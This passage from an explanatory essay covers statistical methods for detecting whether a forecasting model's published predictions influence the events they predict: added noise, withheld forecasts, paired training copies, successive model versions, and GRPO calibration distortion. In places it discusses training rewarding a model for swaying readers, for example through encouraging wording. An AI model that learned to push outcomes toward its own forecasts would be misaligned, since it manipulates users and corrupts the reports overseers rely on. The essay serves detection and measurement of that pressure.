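Most of the slopes used so far are assumptions. A service that publishes forecasts could measure its own slope, but its ordinary records may not be enough, however many it has. If the exercise app always gives the same forecast to users with the same history, its records can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the history. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when the forecast is a fixed function of what the model sees, such data can't identify the forecast's effect without further assumptions.

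They also simulated the problem with census records by making the predictions influence the outcomes. When the predictions were fixed functions of the records, a model that received the published prediction as an extra input did worse under a new set of predictions than a model without it. When the published predictions contained random variation, the model with the extra input stayed accurate, while the other model's errors grew with the strength of the influence.

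A language model's answers vary, but the variation is sometimes related to evidence about the event. A model that searches the web may announce 0.85 instead of 0.80 because one of its searches found encouraging news. The event is then more likely for reasons unrelated to readers, but a regression of outcomes on the model's deviations would attribute the difference to the forecast's influence. If a deviation of 0.05 typically reflects evidence that raises the event's probability by one percentage point, the estimated slope is too high by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which is 20 times the slope in the running example.

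### Adding noise to published forecasts

A service can avoid this problem by supplying the randomness itself. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed the method for search engines in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. In their example, a classifier estimates how likely a search result is to be news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features results with high estimates, people click on them more, which raises the next estimate.

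The most direct test would be to switch the classifier off for some results. But other software may not work sensibly without it, and in a large system engineers can't list every way a prediction might get back to the model. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number to each published prediction and regress the model's next prediction on that number. Because the number is random, it can be related to the next prediction only through the published prediction's effects.

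Their first theorem gives the precision of this estimate when the effect is linear. With n predictions, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

(natural variance)/(n × variance of the added noise),

where the natural variance is how much the next predictions would vary anyway. Their second theorem reduces it. Today's prediction usually says a lot about tomorrow's, so the analyst can subtract the expected next prediction and count only the variation that remains.

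To measure influence on events, the service instead regresses the outcome on the added noise. If all questions have the same event probability, the same theorem gives the estimate a variance of q(1 − q)/(ns²), where s is now the standard deviation of the added noise. This is the earlier signal-to-noise formula in another form.

Subtracting what the current forecast predicts helps much less when measuring the push on the event than on the next forecast. If half of the forecasts are 0.8 and half are 0.2, it lowers the event's variance from 0.25 to 0.16, so the test needs 36 percent fewer resolved cases. The remaining variance is chance, which no forecast can remove. For the next forecast, suppose that today's forecast predicts tomorrow's to within a standard deviation of 0.02. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a slope of 0.01 would be two standard errors from zero after 6,400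 cases, compared with 2.56 million for the same slope in the event.

Measuring how a forecast changes the next forecast is easier than measuring how it changes the event, but can't replace it. A forecaster that reads the news may raise its next forecast because newspapers repeated its last one, even though the event is no more likely. A forecast that sets off a bank run does change the event, but there is no next forecast once the bank has failed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue more generally that sequences of predictions alone can't reveal a prediction's effect on the outcome.

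Wager and colleagues piloted their method on a classifier that a search engine was using and was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from its logs, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the other half. The feedback consisted of about half a dozen rules that raised certain features whenever the previous published prediction was above even odds. They simulated five periods and added noise to the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 0.016 in probability for a forecast of 0.8.

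The estimated feedback curve had roughly the right shape, even though the planted rules broke the method's assumption that feedback adds to the next prediction. The curve included a jump at even odds, where the researchers had set the regression to allow one. In six further simulations, one of which had no feedback, the method recovered the true curve each time. The pilot is good evidence that the regression can find feedback of the size the researchers planted. It does not estimate how much the live classifier affected its own predictions, and none of its outcomes were events in the world.

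The people who use the forecasts must not see the original number. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a classifier that estimates whether a search has commercial intent. If the advertising team fetches more advertisements for searches with high scores, competition raises the price of a click, and the higher price raises the score further. To measure this effect, the classifier's owners would secretly add noise to the score and give other teams only the noisy version.

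More noise makes the feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, using each week's estimate of the feedback to correct the next predictions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 seemed about right when the random errors in the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. With noise of 0.1, the corrections were erratic. With noise of 1.3, the early predictions were poor and the later ones were hardly steadier than with 0.7.

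Noise of 0.05 worsens a probability forecaster's average Brier score by about 0.0025. Doubling the noise cuts the number of resolutions needed to a quarter but makes the loss on each one four times as large, so the total loss stays the same. Detecting a slope of 0.01 at two standard errors worsens the total Brier score by about 6,400 points, whatever the size of the noise. If the main concern is the largest error that any reader sees, Wager and colleagues suggest randomly raising or lowering each forecast by the same fixed amount. Spreading the noise evenly between those two limits would require three times as many resolutions.

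Some services could not run this experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that for a lender, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation currently rules out. The experiment also covers only the range of forecasts that the noise produces. If the app publishes values between 0.75 and 0.85, estimating how users would respond to a forecast of 0.3 requires assuming that the slope is the same there.

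### Withholding forecasts and comparing trained copies

The regression measures how readers respond, which doesn't depend on the training method. A service that scores all its sampled answers against one outcome could have a slope of 0.1 and still have no push toward influence in its training. To measure the push, the service has to examine how training changes the model.

A service could publish a random half of its forecasts and withhold the rest. It would train two copies of the same starting model with the same settings. One copy would make the published forecasts and the other would make the withheld ones, which nobody reads, with each learning from the scores of its own forecasts. Biases in the training algorithm affect both copies, so a systematic difference between them estimates the effect of influence on training.

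Part of that difference comes from accurate forecasting. In the running example, suppose that people who see no forecast behave as if they had read 0.5. Events whose forecasts are withheld then happen 79.7 percent of the time, and the second copy learns to forecast 0.797. An accurate forecast from the first copy would be 0.8, because publication makes the event more likely, but the reward for influence raises its forecast to 0.803. That reward therefore accounts for only half of the 0.006 gap.

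A variation on this design removes the honest part. For each event, the first copy supplies the forecast that the service publishes, and the second supplies one that nobody reads. Both learn from the same outcomes, so training for accuracy moves both to 0.8, but only the first copy's updates contain the influence term. The expected difference between their forecasts is 0.003. If the analyst averages each copy's forecasts over the whole run, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 5.1 million events, twice the usual 2.56 million, because each copy has its own noise.

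Training also adds randomness of its own, through the order of the data and the sampling of answers. Developers can average this out by repeating the run with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. But ten runs on stored records of the same 100,000 events still use only 100,000 outcomes, and if those happened to favour high forecasts, all ten runs will tend to drift upward together. It is safer to divide the events into ten blocks and train a separate pair of copies on each. The variation in the difference between copies across the ten pairs then reflects both the randomness in training and the chance in the outcomes. This takes 20 training runs and doesn't reduce the number of events required.

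Comparing copies can reveal channels nobody thought to test, which is a large advantage over adding noise. For example, if raters who don't know which copy wrote each explanation find the first copy's explanations more encouraging, training has probably rewarded encouragement.

If the service withholds whole forecasts, it can also get some evidence of the push without training any copies, by comparing how often published and withheld events happen. Under the same assumption about people who see no forecast, the two rates differ by 0.3 percentage points for events near 80 percent, a difference that reaches two standard errors after about 284,000 events. That is a ninth of the usual number, because the contrast between 0.8 and 0.5 is much larger than a deviation of 0.05. To convert the difference into a slope, the service would need to know what people believe when they see no forecast. Publishing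 a forecast may also affect the outcome just by drawing attention to the event, whatever number the forecast gives.

Withholding forecasts means that some people go without one that might have helped them. An exercise app could do this easily, but a school would find it hard to justify withholding a warning about a student.

### Comparing successive versions of a model

Hardt proposes a method that requires no experiment, only three successive versions of a model that its owner keeps retraining on new outcomes. In his retraining recursion, each change in the forecast is the previous change multiplied by the feedback coefficient. If the three forecasts are f₀, f₁ and f₂, the coefficient is therefore

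(f₂ − f₁)/(f₁ − f₀).

In the earlier retraining example, the forecast goes from 0.792 to 0.79992 and then to 0.7999992. The changes are 0.00792 and 0.0000792, and dividing the second by the first gives the influence slope, 0.01. The same three forecasts give the fixed point, 0.8, so the owner could set the forecast to 0.8 without further retraining. For a model that answers many questions, the formula combines the changes across all of them. If retraining also penalises large predictions, the owner has to correct the ratio for the penalty.

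Hardt's result assumes that each version learns from unlimited data. With 100,000 events per round, sampling noise moves the learned forecast by about 0.0013, 16 times the second change. The service would need roughly 200 million events in each of the two rounds for a slope of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero.

The method also requires a model that has not yet settled. Once it has, luck causes nearly all of the changes between versions, and the formula gives a seriously wrong answer. If one version's forecast is too high by chance, the change leading to it is upward and the next change is usually downward. With a true slope of 0.01 and many separate questions, the ratio of these changes averages about −0.5, which would look to the owner like strong self-defeating influence.

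The estimate can also be wrong because the world changes between retrainings. Suppose that before the second retraining, warmer weather raises everyone's chance of exercising by 0.1 percentage points. The second change is then 0.00108 instead of 0.00008, and the estimated slope is 0.14. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates feedback when the environment or people's responses change between rounds, unless one can restrict how they change.

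The owner could make the movement larger by starting from a forecast of 0.7. About 1.3 million events in each round would then be enough, or 2.6 million in all. But randomly adding or subtracting 0.05 within a single period would require no more events than this, and it would also protect the estimate from changes in the weather. Comparing successive versions is more useful where feedback is strong, as on a video platform whose predictions largely determine what people watch.

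### What a null result rules out

Suppose the app adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 100,000 forecasts of events with an 80 percent chance. The standard error of the estimated slope is 0.4/(0.05 × √100,000), or about 0.025. Even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with slopes between about −0.05 and 0.05. With a slope of 0.05 and a fixed point of 0.8, training on influence could raise the forecast by 0.017.

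| Resolutions | Standard error of the slope | Largest slope still compatible with an estimate of zero | Displacement at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 2.56 million | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

With 100,000 resolutions, the experiment could rule out the slope of 0.4 from the bank example, but it could hardly distinguish a slope of 0.01 from zero. If the true slope were 0.01, the result would be statistically significant about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if there were no influence. The range of slopes compatible with the result also shifts with the estimate. An estimate of 0.03, for example, would not be significant but would be compatible with slopes up to 0.08.

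The experiment measures an average over all users, so it would probably miss the responsive minority in the earlier example, the 2.5 percent of forecasts with a slope of 0.4. An analyst who could identify those 2,500 cases and test them separately would find a slope about 2.5 standard errors from zero. The analyst would have to choose such groups before seeing the results, because even with no influence, about one group in 20 would pass the test by chance.

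A null result for the stated probability also doesn't rule out a large effect from wording, or from any other unpenalised channel that the experiment didn't vary. The app could test wording in the same way, by giving half of its users a neutral explanation and half an encouraging one. With 100,000 forecasts, the standard error of the difference in exercise rates would be about 0.25 percentage points, so the one-point effect assumed earlier would be easy to detect. The result would apply only to those two explanations, and training could still find a more effective one.

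### Overconfidence that has nothing to do with influence

When influence is self-fulfilling, training pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1, so a developer might look for influence by checking whether forecasts are becoming overconfident. This takes much less data than measuring the slope. If the model forecasts 0.803 and the event happens 80 percent of the time, the gap is two standard errors from zero after about 70,000 resolved forecasts. But the check can't show what caused the gap, and some training methods produce far larger gaps without any influence.

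The clearest case is the distortion described earlier, which comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* tested this on artificial data with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a yes. A very simple model learned to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with a logarithmic score as its reward. After training with GRPO, it gave 0.99 for every category with a chance above one half and 0.01 for every category below. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO, RLOO (another policy-gradient method), and GRPO without the division.

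The same thing happened when a 4-billion-parameter language model learned to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell in real experiments. The average gap was 0.29 under GRPO and at most 0.04 under the other methods. The experiments were over before training began, so the predictions could not have influenced them. All the methods had nearly the same accuracy, measured as the share of predictions on the right side of one half, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

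Ye and colleagues extend the analysis of this distortion to questions with several possible outcomes. They show that for large groups, GRPO trains the model toward a distorted target. Their formula for the target divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores for that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. (A small constant that prevents division by zero makes little difference if the scores vary enough.) For an event with an 80 percent chance and answers close to 0.8, Brier scores vary about four times as much if the event fails to happen as if it happens, so the formula gives a target of 0.94. Once the forecast has risen to 0.94, the target is 0.98. By comparison, influence with a slope of 0.01 moves the forecast only to 0.803.

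With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, so it doesn't always look like overconfidence. It did look like overconfidence in Ye and colleagues' experiments. They trained a language model on past events with and without the division, rewarding it with either the Brier score or a logarithmic score. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse, mainly by harming calibration, while the model picked the right outcome about as often.

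Adding noise to published forecasts avoids this confusion, because the regression measures how events respond, regardless of how the model came to its forecast. Comparing trained copies also helps, but only if the distortion is mild. If GRPO has already driven both copies to 0.99, a difference of 0.003 can't appear between them, so a developer should remove GRPO's division before looking for influence.
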